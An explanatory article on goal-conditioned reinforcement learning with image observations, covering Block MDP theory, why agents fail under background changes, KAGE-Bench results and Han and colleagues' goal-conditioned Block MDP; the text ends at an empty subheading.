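# Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning under spurious visual shifts: Block MDP theory and the limits of current methods

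## What is a goal-conditioned agent, and what is a spurious visual shift?

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, by trial and error, to achieve any of a range of goals that a user may specify. For example, a robot arm can learn to push an object to whichever spot on a table the user picks. Many such agents observe their surroundings only through a camera, and the user specifies the goal with a photograph of the object already in place. This avoids the need for a separate system that measures the object's position. However, the agent's behaviour can come to depend on anything the camera records, so a new tablecloth may be enough to make a previously reliable skill fail.

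A spurious factor is a part of the image, such as the background, that affects neither the task's dynamics (how the physical situation responds to actions) nor whether the agent reaches its goal. A spurious visual shift is a change in such factors between training and use. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) studies how these shifts affect goal-conditioned agents. In one of its tasks, a robot arm has to push a small puck across a table to a target position. The arm practises on three table textures, then has to do the same task on a fourth without practising on it first. Each texture makes one environment, meaning a version of the task with its own visual appearance. The arm, the puck, the physics and the possible targets are the same in all four.

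### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of a problem like this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives its five parts in the usual notation. The states are the situations that can arise. In the simulated pushing task that Han and colleagues took from *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018), the state consists of the positions of the gripper and the puck. The actions are what the agent can do at each step, which in that task is to set the gripper's velocity. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward R(s, a) is a number that scores the step. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets how much later rewards count.

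"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whether the assumption holds depends on what the state includes. A puck can keep sliding after the arm lets go, so its next position depends on its velocity as well as its current position. For a similar task on a different robot, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) used a state of 52 numbers that included the velocities of the puck and the arm's joints.

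A policy π(a | s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some step onward,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, the value Nair and colleagues used, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. The value function V^π(s) is the agent's expected return when it starts in state s and follows policy π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when it starts in s, takes action a first, and then follows π. The agent tries to learn a policy that maximizes expected return. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks represent the policy and the value functions, because no table could hold an entry for every position of the arm and puck.

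### One policy, many goals

An ordinary MDP builds a single objective into its reward. If the user wants the puck ten centimetres further left, the reward changes and training has to start again. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea of one agent for many goals to Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 work. The Horde system (2011) kept a separate value function for each goal but trained them all on the same experience. In 2015, universal value function approximators replaced those separate functions with one network that takes the goal as an extra input.

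*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the setup that most later work shares. Every goal g has its own reward function. Each attempt, or episode, begins with a starting state and a goal, which stays fixed until the episode ends. The policy π(a | s, g) and the Q-function Q(s, a, g) both take the goal as an input, so one network can be shared across goals. This sharing also lets the agent learn from failure. For example, if the agent was meant to move a puck to the left corner but the puck ended up in the middle, the algorithm can relabel the recorded states and actions with the goal "middle" and train on them as a success.

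The reward is often simple. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) uses a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and the task ends at the goal. If each action has only one possible outcome, the best achievable value is γ raised to the number of steps on the shortest route. With γ = 0.99, the value is 0.90 for a goal ten steps away and 0.61 for a goal fifty steps away.

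Han and colleagues chose a different objective, which for a single environment and a single goal reads

J(π) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = g).

This is the probability of being at the goal, averaged over time with later steps discounted; the factor (1 − γ) makes the weights sum to 1. They then average it over goals and environments. The two choices can give different results. An arm that knocks the puck through the target and off the far side succeeds under the first rule but scores almost nothing under the second, which rewards keeping the puck at the target.

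### From images to representations

So far the policy has taken the state itself as input. When the agent instead receives camera images and its goal is also an image, it needs a way to measure how far the current image is from the goal image. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly. Suppose the two images differ only in where a puck lies on a plain table. Once the two puck positions no longer overlap, the pixel difference is the same whether the puck is five centimetres from its goal or fifty, so the agent can't use it to tell which way to push.

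The usual remedy is an encoder, a neural network Φ that turns an image x into a short vector z = Φ(x), called the representation. The policy takes this vector as input instead of the image. A good encoder keeps the information needed for the task and drops the rest. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car, which needs the positions of other vehicles and the state of the traffic lights but can ignore the colour of the buildings.

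One common way to train an encoder is to pair it with a decoder, which approximately reconstructs the original image from the encoder's vector. The pair is called an autoencoder, and training adjusts both networks to make the copy as close as possible to the original. Because the vector is far shorter than the image, the encoder has to summarise. (For the pushing task, Han and colleagues' main baseline used a vector of 15 numbers.) A variational autoencoder also partly organises the space of vectors. Its encoder outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve instead of a single point, and a second term in the training objective pulls those curves towards one standard bell curve. An algorithm can then draw a random vector from the standard curve and treat it as a plausible scene.

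Nair and colleagues built a goal-reaching agent on this basis. They trained a variational autoencoder on camera images, gave the policy the encoded current image and the encoded goal image, and defined the reward as minus the distance between the two vectors. During practice, the agent set its own goals by drawing random vectors. On a real arm, after about 25,000 steps of experience, the puck stopped an average of 4.5 cm from its target over 15 trials, compared with 14.9 cm for hindsight experience replay working directly on the images. The result shows that distances between representations can guide learning where distances between pixels fail. It does not show whether the agent would still work on a table that looks different. That question matters more with this design because the policy's inputs and its training reward all depend on the same encoder.

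### Domain generalisation and its neighbours

The test over the fourth table tests domain generalisation, a term from supervised learning, where "domain" means what "environment" means here. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines the problem as learning from several domains that pose the same task, then doing well in another domain without having seen any data from it. For an agent, this means performing well in an environment that never appeared in training, with no further learning there.

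Domain adaptation is easier because it allows data from the test domain. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a survey of both fields, makes the same distinction, with adaptation using samples from the target domain, typically without labels, and generalisation using none. In the pushing task, adaptation would let the arm collect pictures of the fourth table, and perhaps adjust its encoder to them, before being scored. Generalisation allows no such pictures, so the learner must assume that something holds in both the old environments and the new one, without data to check that assumption.

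The rule is easy to break by accident. A researcher who tries twenty settings of an algorithm and keeps the one that does best on the test domain has used test data to tune it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran eight specialised methods on seven image-classification datasets with controlled tuning, and found that plain training on the pooled data matched or beat them. On PACS, a standard dataset, plain training reached 85.7% accuracy, against 84.5% for the best earlier published result, though a larger network accounts for some of that lead. Han and colleagues followed the rule by tuning their method on separate validation environments and reporting results on others.

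In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give practical reasons for studying agents that get no training in the environment where they will be deployed. Reinforcement learning often needs too many trials and is too risky to carry out during deployment, and even a robot that will keep learning has to behave tolerably from the start. They concede that real deployments will often permit some adaptation. They also warn that good performance in arbitrary unseen environments isn't possible without further assumptions about what the environments have in common. The Block MDP, in which every image comes from exactly one hidden state, is one such assumption.

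Kirk and colleagues sort the differences between training and test into four kinds: starting states, dynamics, observations and reward. A target position the arm has never tried is a change of reward, since each goal has its own reward. A heavier puck is a change of dynamics, and a new table texture changes only the observations. Coping with one kind of change is little evidence of coping with the others, so an arm that handles every target on a familiar table may still fail on an unfamiliar one. Benchmarks often combine several kinds. Of the 55 that the survey lists, 29 vary the observations, but only 10 of those vary nothing else. A poor score on one of the other 19 is not enough to tell whether the new images caused it.

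The generalisation gap, the return in training minus the return in testing, can also be misleading. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, so the gap means little without the test return.

### Which changes are spurious in the pushing task

| Change | What it alters | Spurious? |
|---|---|---|
| Table texture | The image only | Yes |
| Video playing behind the arm | The image only, differently at each step | Yes |
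| Lighting | The image only, while the puck stays visible | Yes |
| Colour of the arm | The image only | Yes |
| Friction between puck and table | How far a push carries the puck | No |
| Mass of the puck | How the puck responds to a push | No |
| Position of the puck or the target | The state or the goal | No |

An agent needs to respond to differences in friction and mass. If it ignored them, it would push a heavy puck too gently and a light one too hard. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues varied 95 physical and timing parameters during training, including friction and mass, and gave their policy a memory so that it could infer the puck's properties from how the puck had recently moved.

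The division is clean in a simulator, where changing the table's texture changes only its appearance. On a real table, felt and varnished wood differ in friction as well as looks, so a change of surface is only partly spurious. *VIGOR* (2026) includes camera position among seven kinds of visual distraction, alongside changes of background colour and background video. Moving the camera does not affect the physics, but it does change where the puck appears in the image. If little else is in view, a puck on the left seen from one angle can look just like a puck in the middle seen from another, and then no encoder can tell the two states apart from a single image.

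Large pretrained models still have this problem. *What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested two vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements, on a simulated task of picking up an object and placing it on a plate. After ordinary reinforcement learning fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in 63.5% of trials on unseen table textures and 28.5% under unseen lighting, while OpenVLA succeeded in 87.0% and 72.1%. Both did better when the target object lay in unseen positions and orientations (56.5% and 83.6%) than under unseen lighting. The sizes of these two shifts are not strictly comparable, but it is striking that success was lower under new lighting, since only moving the object requires the robot to move differently.

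## Why does an agent fail when only the background changes?

Suppose the arm in the pushing task works well on its three training tables and fails on the fourth. Only the look of the table has changed, so the cause must be how the agent responds to the image. It could be background reliance, where some feature of the background correlated with reward or progress in training and the agent learned to use it as a cue. Or it could be representation shift, where the agent never used the background as a cue, but the unfamiliar one pushes its representation to values the policy did not encounter in training. A remedy for one may not help with the other. For instance, hiding a misleading cue during training doesn't prepare the agent for a table it has never seen.

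### Background reliance

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses the term observational overfitting for agents that overfit to parts of the observation that have no bearing on the task's dynamics. Its main example is the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. The agent trained on 47 levels, where it was rewarded for moving right, and then played 11 levels it had not seen. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. These features correlate with progress because the timer advances and the scenery scrolls backwards as the character runs forwards.

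Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the mean test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. So the agents had relied on the scoreboard, and this lowered their test reward. But covering it raised the reward by only about a tenth, so most of the difficulty of the new levels had other causes.

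A simplified task from the same paper shows how training leads to this reliance. The puck is at position s, the target is at 0, and the agent gets a single push a, which moves the puck to s + a. The correct push is a = −s. The agent receives a real signal and a background reading. The signal equals s in every environment, while the background reading equals s in the one training environment but is unrelated to s elsewhere. The policy multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results. In the training environment, weights of −1 on the signal and 0 on the background give the correct push, but so do 0 and −1, or −0.5 and −0.5. All three pairs therefore earn the same reward in training.

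Gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the solution with the smallest weights, which here gives both readings a weight of −0.5. In a new environment, where the background reading no longer tracks the puck, the agent pushes only half as far as it should. In Song and colleagues' full version, the readings are long vectors and each of m training environments has its own background. Their solution implies that the real signal supplies m/(m + 1) of the correct push. That is half with one environment, three quarters with three, and 91% with ten.

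How much a network can learn from the background alone depends on its design. In another test, Song and colleagues built synthetic images and showed the networks only the part that would not carry over to new levels. A simple convolutional network still mastered 30 training levels, but not 50, while a deeper one could not master even two. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the problem to ordinary supervised learning, in that many policies may fit the training data but few capture how the task works.

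### Representation shift

An agent learns to rely on the background only if the background carries information about the state. A table's texture usually carries none, because it looks the same wherever the puck lies. The agent can still fail when the texture changes, because it never learned to ignore the new texture.

The simplest example is a policy that multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results to choose its push. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the pixel's value, so if a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, its weight keeps its random starting value. If the table is then changed to white, that pixel becomes 1 and the policy adds the random weight to its push. Many such pixels can add up to a large error. Song and colleagues proved more generally that, in their one-push task, gradient descent never corrects the random starting weights in directions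 that the training observations do not cover.

They also derived an exact formula for the expected error in new environments. One term comes from the smallest-weight solution, which relies partly on the background, and the other from random starting weights that training leaves in place. With their default sizes (10 state dimensions, 1,000 background dimensions and 10 training environments), the reliance term is about 0.05, and the leftover term is 50 times the variance of the starting weights. If these weights have a standard deviation of 1, the leftover term is 50, ten times the error from never pushing. With a standard deviation of about 0.03, a common choice for a layer with a thousand inputs, it is roughly 0.05, the same as the reliance term. Even in this very simple task, which term is larger depends on the starting weights.

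Deep networks are not linear, but a similar argument applies to the representation. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, analysed agents that train on clean images and are tested with distractors. They assume that the policy is smooth, so that moving the representation by some distance changes the action by at most L_π times that distance. If the dynamics and starting states stay the same, their bound on the change in return is

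|J_test − J_train| ≤ L_r · L_π · ϱ · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ).

Here ϱ is the furthest the distractor moves the representation of any image, L_r is how much the reward can change per unit change in the action, and T + 1 is the episode length. With γ = 0.99 and a long episode, the last factor approaches 100, so small errors at each step can add up.

However, the formula does not account for how the altered actions change where the puck goes next, because its proof compares rewards along a single sequence of states. For a reward that depends only on the puck's position, L_r is zero, so the formula predicts no loss even for an arm that pushes the wrong way. The sounder step-by-step result is that, in any given state, the action changes by at most L_π times the shift in the representation. This is only an upper limit, and a large shift does no harm if the policy does not respond to changes in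 that direction.

### Why reward does not penalise either failure

Reward depends on the state and the action, and not on which pixels led to the action. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, make this precise for agents that act on the current image alone. For each state, take all the images that an environment can show for it, and average the policy's action probabilities over those images. The result is a policy defined on states, which they call the induced state policy:

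π_ξ(a | s) = ∫ π(a | o) O_ξ(do | s),

where o is an image and O_ξ gives the probability of each image of state s under visual settings ξ. They prove that the image-based policy earns exactly the return that its induced state policy would earn if it could see the states directly.

Two agents that act alike in every state on the training images therefore earn the same return, even if one relies on the puck and the other on the background. Training on reward doesn't correct the second agent. Representation shift also goes undetected, because the agent's response to a white table doesn't affect its return if no training image contains one. Training on reward can reduce reliance on a cue only if the cue stops working somewhere in training, which is why more environments help in the one-push task.

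The training score is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will perform on unseen levels. Song and colleagues trained 16 network designs on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game. Thirteen of them reached the full training score of 10 but scored only 3 to 6.5 on unseen levels. CoinRun's levels also differ in layout, so the backgrounds alone did not cause the lower scores.

### KAGE-Bench: changing one visual property at a time

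KAGE-Bench, which Cherepanov and colleagues released in January 2026, isolates the effect of appearance. Its task is a two-dimensional platform game in which a character has 500 steps to run and jump over uneven ground. A run succeeds if the character covers a distance of 490, and a near-perfect run covers about 500. The reward increases when the character covers new ground and decreases with jumping, standing still and time taken.

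The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings. The two settings in each pair differ in one visual parameter but share the same physics and reward. The agent was a convolutional network trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It received one colour image at a time and had no memory of earlier ones. Each training run lasted 25 million steps, and there were ten runs per pair, each from a different random start. The table gives the average results for each kind of change.

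| What changed | Pairs | Success rate, training setting | Success rate, test setting | Fall in distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters (brightness, hue, noise and others) | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 11.7% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 20.8% |
| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30.5% |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4.0% |
| Appearance of the character | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2.4% |

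The average success rate over the ten background pairs was 0.42, but results differed sharply with the training background. In five pairs the agent trained on plain black, and its success rate on other backgrounds was between 0.01 and 0.07. With random noise as the background, success fell from 0.90 to 0.01 and distance fell by 72.8%. Even plain purple reduced success to 0.07. In the other five pairs the agent trained on coloured or pictorial backgrounds, and its success rate on new ones was between 0.65 and 0.98. Agents that trained on three background pictures did no worse on a fourth.

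A plain black background looks the same at every point in the game, so the agent can't have used it as a cue. Representation shift is therefore the more likely explanation for the collapse, although Cherepanov and colleagues did not measure the representations.

Distractors hurt performance most when they looked like the agent's character. For an agent trained with a teal circle as its character, adding seven more teal circles cut success from 0.75 to 0.06, but distance fell by only 12.8%. Circles of a different colour reduced success from 0.99 to 0.57. Other characters standing at fixed places in the level made almost no difference, even when they looked like the agent's own. The seven look-alikes may also pose a harder problem than an unfamiliar background, because a single image may not show which circle the agent controls.

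Across the benchmark, the agents usually kept moving but stopped finishing the course. In the most extreme case, random colour changes cut success from 0.80 to 0.07 while the distance covered rose slightly. This is partly because success requires covering almost the whole course, so a short delay can turn a success into a failure with little effect on distance. Moving forward also requires little vision. A policy that always runs right and jumps, without looking at the image, succeeds 59% of the time, though its constant jumping gives it a very low return of about −5,000. On average, the trained agents succeeded less often than this policy on new backgrounds.

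These results have several limitations. Cherepanov and colleagues recorded the best value of each measure at any checkpoint during training, so the test scores are closer to upper limits than to what a user would get from the final agent. The best distance and the best success rate may also come from different checkpoints. Results vary widely between runs. The nine filter pairs share one training setting, yet their average training success ranges from 0.60 to 1.00. The researchers also chose the 34 pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of agent, so the ranking of the six kinds of change may not hold for other agents or tasks.

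The researchers also tried remedies on eight of the hardest pairs. Covering random patches of the training images with colour raised test success on seven of the pairs, for example from 0.06 to 0.34 with the seven look-alikes. When the platform colour changed, it lowered success from 0.32 to 0.04. Several methods that crop or shift the images failed to learn the game at all, probably because the agent needs exact screen positions to time its jumps.

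### What image goals add

In KAGE-Bench the game computes the reward from the character's true position, so a new background can't corrupt it. An agent with image goals lacks this protection. Skew-Fit, the method that Han and colleagues build on, uses the same kind of reward as Nair and colleagues' agent,

r = −‖z(s) − z(g)‖,

where z(s) and z(g) represent the current image and the goal image. If the encoder keeps information about the background, that information enters the policy's observation z(s), its goal z(g) and the reward computed from the two.

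A change of background can have a large effect on the reward. Suppose the encoder turns each image into two numbers, the puck's position in centimetres and a number for the look of the table. The target is at 0 and the puck is at 10. The goal photograph shows an oak table, which the encoder maps to 2, but the arm is working on a white table, which it maps to 26. Then z(s) = (10, 26) and z(g) = (0, 2), and the distance between them is √(10² + 24²) = 26, where the 24 comes from the table and the 10 from the puck.

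| Puck's distance from target | Reward if both images show the same table | Reward if the tables differ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | −10 | −26.00 |
| 9 cm | −9 | −25.63 |
| 1 cm | −1 | −24.02 |
| 0 cm | 0 | −24.00 |

When the tables match, every centimetre of progress adds 1 to the reward. When they differ, the first centimetre adds 0.37 and the last adds 0.02, so the agent has almost no incentive to place the puck exactly. Background changes can also affect the reward more than the agent's actions do. If a passing shadow changes the table's number from 26 to 25 while the puck is at 10 cm, the reward rises by 0.92, about two and a half times the gain from pushing the puck one centimetre closer. The agent could also learn to cover part of the table with its arm if that brought the number closer to the goal's.

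This false reward causes harm during training. Under domain generalisation, the agent doesn't learn on the new table, so a wrong reward there can't change its policy. But an agent that practises on several tables may get mismatched goals throughout training. If it draws random vectors as goals, as Nair and colleagues' agent did, a goal may not match the table in front of the arm.

The new table can cause failure through both the observation and the goal. Taking the goal photograph on the same table helps, because the table's number is then the same in both vectors and cancels out of the distance. But the policy receives the vectors, not just the distance, and its training may never have included a table number of 26. Real encoders also seldom represent the puck and the table with separate numbers. If the white table makes the encoder place the puck at 6 instead of 10 and the target at 5 instead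 of 0, the distance between them comes out as 1 cm instead of 10 cm, even though both images show the same table.

Han and colleagues measured how far the background moves the representation in practice. Their latent error rate compares images of the same state in two environments:

Err(Φ) = average of ‖Φ(xᵉ(s)) − Φ(xᵉ⁰(s))‖ / ‖Φ(xᵉ(s))‖,

where xᵉ(s) is the image of state s in environment e, and e₀ is a reference environment. A value of 0 means that the background makes no difference. In the example above, with the puck at 10 cm and the oak table as the reference, the rate is 24/27.9, or 0.86. Plain Skew-Fit had a high latent error rate even in the environments it trained in, although it performed well there. Its encoder learns partly by reconstructing images, and in the pushing task the camera sees little besides the table, so an encoder that dropped the table's texture would reconstruct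 most of each image badly.

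## What does the Block MDP framework assume, and what do goals add?

An encoder that kept the puck's position and dropped the table's texture would prevent both background reliance and representation shift. Such an encoder can exist only if every image shows where the puck is. The Block MDP makes this requirement a formal assumption. Later work extends the framework to several environments, backgrounds that change over time, and goals.

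### Hidden states and disjoint blocks

*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) defined the Block MDP to study how an agent can explore efficiently when it sees only rich observations such as images. The model has finite sets of hidden states and actions, and a possibly infinite set of observations. In hidden state s, the agent receives observation x with probability q(x | s), where q is the emission function. The agent then chooses an action a, and the hidden state changes to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a).

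So far this describes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, where one image may not be enough to tell which state the agent is in. The best action can then depend on everything the agent has seen and done. Du and colleagues rule this out with one more assumption. The support of q(· | s) is the set of images that state s can produce, and the supports of different states must not overlap:

supp q(· | s₁) ∩ supp q(· | s₂) = ∅ whenever s₁ ≠ s₂.

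The images therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each state. A block can contain any number of images, but no image belongs to two blocks. It follows that there is a perfect decoder f\*, a function that maps every image to the state that produced it. The probability of the next image is then

P(x′ | x, a) = q(x′ | f\*(x′)) · p(f\*(x′) | f\*(x), a).

The first factor is the probability that the new state produces that image, and the second is the probability that the action leads to the new state. The formula uses nothing earlier than the current image and action, so the agent needs no memory. In principle, the agent could treat every image as a separate state, but there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a good decoder reduces the problem to a small MDP with one entry per hidden state.

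Du and colleagues concede that disjointness looks like a severe assumption, but argue that without it, efficient learning is impossible if the reward can depend arbitrarily on the hidden state. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that Block MDPs are as general a class as MDPs, since any MDP becomes a Block MDP if each observation is treated as its own state. But the assumption becomes restrictive when the task fixes the states in advance, for example as the positions of the gripper and the puck.

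A common difficulty is that a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of recorded robot control with visual distractors, addresses this by giving the agent three consecutive frames as one observation.

Disjointness guarantees that a decoder exists, but not that the agent can learn it. To make it learnable, Du and colleagues also require any two states to differ, by some minimum margin, in the probabilities of the state-action pairs that could have come just before them. This condition always holds when each action has only one possible outcome, because one state-action pair can't then lead to two states. It can fail when outcomes are random. If a push sends the puck left or right on a coin flip, and nothing else leads to either position, then the same state-action pairs precede both positions with the same probabilities,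 and the method can't separate them.

### Several environments

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to a family of environments that share the same hidden states, actions, dynamics and reward. Each environment e has its own emission function q_e. The disjointness assumption now applies across the family, so if state s in one environment and state s′ in another can produce the same image, they must be the same state.

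This is stronger than requiring each environment to be a Block MDP on its own. Two environments with different camera angles can each show exactly where the puck is, but together they violate the assumption if one puck position seen from the first angle looks the same as a different position seen from the second.

If the assumption holds, some decoder works in every environment, including those the agent has never seen, but the training images may not determine how it should interpret images from unseen environments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the problem can be arbitrarily difficult if no two environments share any images, and they concentrate on families whose images overlap in structured ways. In their simplest example, the observation is a list of state variables followed by noise variables. In the pushing task, every new texture produces entirely new images. An agent can cope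 with them only because the puck looks much the same on every table, which is a further assumption that the definition of a Block MDP does not include.

### Backgrounds that change over time

In the original Block MDP, the emission function draws each image independently, given the current state. A video playing behind the arm violates this assumption because each frame depends on the one before. The only way to include the video is to make its current frame part of the hidden state. With 100 puck positions and a looping video of 1,000 frames, the number of hidden states rises from 100 to 100,000.

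Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, introduced the exogenous Block MDP, or EX-BMDP, for such cases. Their example is an agent walking through a park, whose camera also records ducks on a pond. The hidden state splits into two parts: the endogenous state s, which the agent can affect, and the exogenous state ξ, which it can't. The two parts start independently and then evolve separately:

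p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ).

The walker's next position depends on its current position and its action, while the ducks' next positions depend only on their current positions. Efroni and colleagues prove that policies that ignore ξ are enough to reach every hidden state with the highest possible probability. An agent exploring the table with the video therefore needs at most 100 such policies, one for each puck position, instead of 100,000.

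An exogenous factor is spurious only if the reward doesn't depend on it. A traffic light, for example, changes regardless of what a driver does, but the driver should still respond to it. The definition of Efroni and colleagues, like the more recent one in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), allows the reward to depend on the whole image, and so on ξ. Luo and colleagues' definition requires the reward not to depend on ξ.

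The division is not always unique. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022) studied a related model in which the agent observes many variables but its actions affect only a few of them. They point out that several ways of dividing the variables may satisfy the equations. For instance, the video frame could count as endogenous, since endogenous variables are defined only as those that actions *may* affect.

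They also show that an agent can create a correlation that the environment does not contain. Suppose a lamp is on in a random half of the episodes, and the agent pushes the puck left when the lamp is on and right when it is off. The lamp has no effect on the puck, but it predicts the puck's position perfectly in the data. A network trained on this data could learn to predict the puck's position from the lamp. The two parts stay independent in the data if the agent's actions depend only on the endogenous state, or if the agent follows a sequence of actions fixed in advance.

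### Adding goals

The goal-conditioned Block MDP, or GBMDP, of Han and colleagues combines these ideas with goals. It is a family of environments, each of which consists of

(S, A, Xᵉ, Tᵉ, G, γ).

The states S, actions A, goals G and discount factor γ are the same in every environment, and every goal is itself a state. The observations Xᵉ and the transition function Tᵉ depend on the environment e. An image has the form xᵉ(s, bᵉ), where s is the state and bᵉ is the environmental factor, such as the texture or the current video frame. Under Tᵉ, the state follows p(s′ | s, a), which is the same in every environment, and the environmental factor follows qᵉ(b′ | b), which depends on e. Each image must correspond to exactly one state across all environments.

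The environmental factor cannot depend on the state, but its appearance in the image can. In a game such as Sonic, the scenery scrolls as the character runs. The GBMDP can represent this with a fixed b (the full picture of the scenery) and a function xᵉ that shows the part of it around the character. The framework therefore allows a cue that tracks progress in training. It cannot represent a chalk trail left on the table by a puck, because the trail depends on where the puck has been. Zhang and colleagues' relaxed version of their model covers this case because it lets the noise depend on the previous state.

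| Model | Environments | What each image must identify | How the background may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block MDP | One | The hidden state | Drawn afresh at each step |
| Multi-environment Block MDP | Many | The hidden state | Drawn afresh at each step; in the relaxed version, according to its own past and the state |
| Exogenous Block MDP | One | The endogenous state and the exogenous state | According to its own past |
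| Goal-conditioned Block MDP | Many | The state, but not the environmental factor | According to its own past |

Han and colleagues average their objective, the discounted probability of being at the goal, over environments and goals:

J(π) = 𝔼ₑ,𝑔 [ (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pᵉ(sₜ = g | g) ].

The environment e and goal g are drawn separately and uniformly. The probability Pᵉ of being at the goal can differ between environments because the policy acts on images.

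In the theory, the policy can receive the goal in any form, but in practice it receives a photograph with its own background, possibly taken at a different table. Disjointness across environments also covers this case. A perfect decoder would map the current image and the goal photograph to two states, and the distance between them would be zero exactly when the puck was in the right place, regardless of how the tables looked. Park and colleagues set similar requirements, but only for the goal's representation, which must contain enough information for an optimal policy and must not change with exogenous noise.

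Han and colleagues make three more assumptions about training:

- **Transitions are nearly deterministic.** The entropy of the next state, a measure of how uncertain it is, must be far below 1, and so must the entropy of the starting state. If a push works as intended 99% of the time and otherwise has one other outcome, the entropy is 0.056. Replaying the same actions in two environments then usually leads to the same state, which is how their method collects matching images. The errors add up, however: the chance that 50 such pushes all work as intended is only 61%.
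- **The agent knows which training environment each image comes from.**
- **The training environments need not be a random sample of all environments.** This is realistic, since a researcher usually picks a few convenient tables. It also means that good results on those tables carry no statistical guarantee for the rest, so a bound on performance in a new environment has to include some measure of how different that environment is.

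### Why one policy can be optimal in every environment

Han and colleagues state without proof that some optimal policy acts identically in all environments. The proof is short if there are finitely many states and actions.

Without the images, the states, actions, dynamics and goals are the same in every environment. For any one goal, J is the return in an ordinary MDP whose reward is 1 − γ for each step spent at the goal and 0 otherwise. Every finite MDP of this kind has an optimal policy π\*(a | s, g) that depends only on the current state.

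Now put the images back. By disjointness there is a decoder f\* that works in all environments, so the agent can follow

π_G(a | x, g) = π\*(a | f\*(x), g).

This policy acts the same way on every image of a state, so the puck moves the same way on every table and J is the same too. No other policy can do better, because the background affects neither the next state nor whether the agent has reached its goal. A policy that reacts to the background is in effect varying its actions at random, which is never better than choosing the best action.

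The proof does not show that every optimal policy is invariant. If two routes to the goal are equally short, an agent could go left on oak tables and right on white ones without losing any reward.

The argument also depends on the dynamics being the same in every environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies environments whose dynamics differ. It proves that if the optimal action for the same state and goal differs between two environments, any policy that is close to optimal in both must carry information that tells them apart. For example, if a table's texture is a clue to its friction, the encoder should keep the texture.

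### A worked example

In this example, a red puck on a table can be in only two positions, left (L) or right (R). Each entry below gives the colour of the image's left half, then its right half.

| State | Oak table (training) | White table (training) | Blue table (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block L: puck on the left | red, oak | red, white | red, blue |
| Block R: puck on the right | oak, red | white, red | blue, red |

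Each row is a block, and no image appears in both rows. The perfect decoder detects which half is red. The agent can *stay*, which leaves the puck where it is, or *switch*, which pushes it to the other side. The puck always starts on the left, the goal is L or R with equal probability, and γ = 0.99. The optimal policy is to stay if the puck is at the goal and to switch otherwise. It scores 1 for goal L and 0.99 for goal R, where it misses the first step's reward, so J = 0.995 on all three tables.

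However, the four training images fit equally well with a decoder that places the puck on the right if the left half is oak or white, and on the left otherwise. On the blue table, this decoder always outputs "left". An agent with goal R therefore switches at every step, so the puck moves back and forth and is at the goal only half of the time. The score for goal R falls to about 0.50, and J to 0.75. The agent fails on the new table even though every assumption of the GBMDP holds.

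#### A table the colour of the puck

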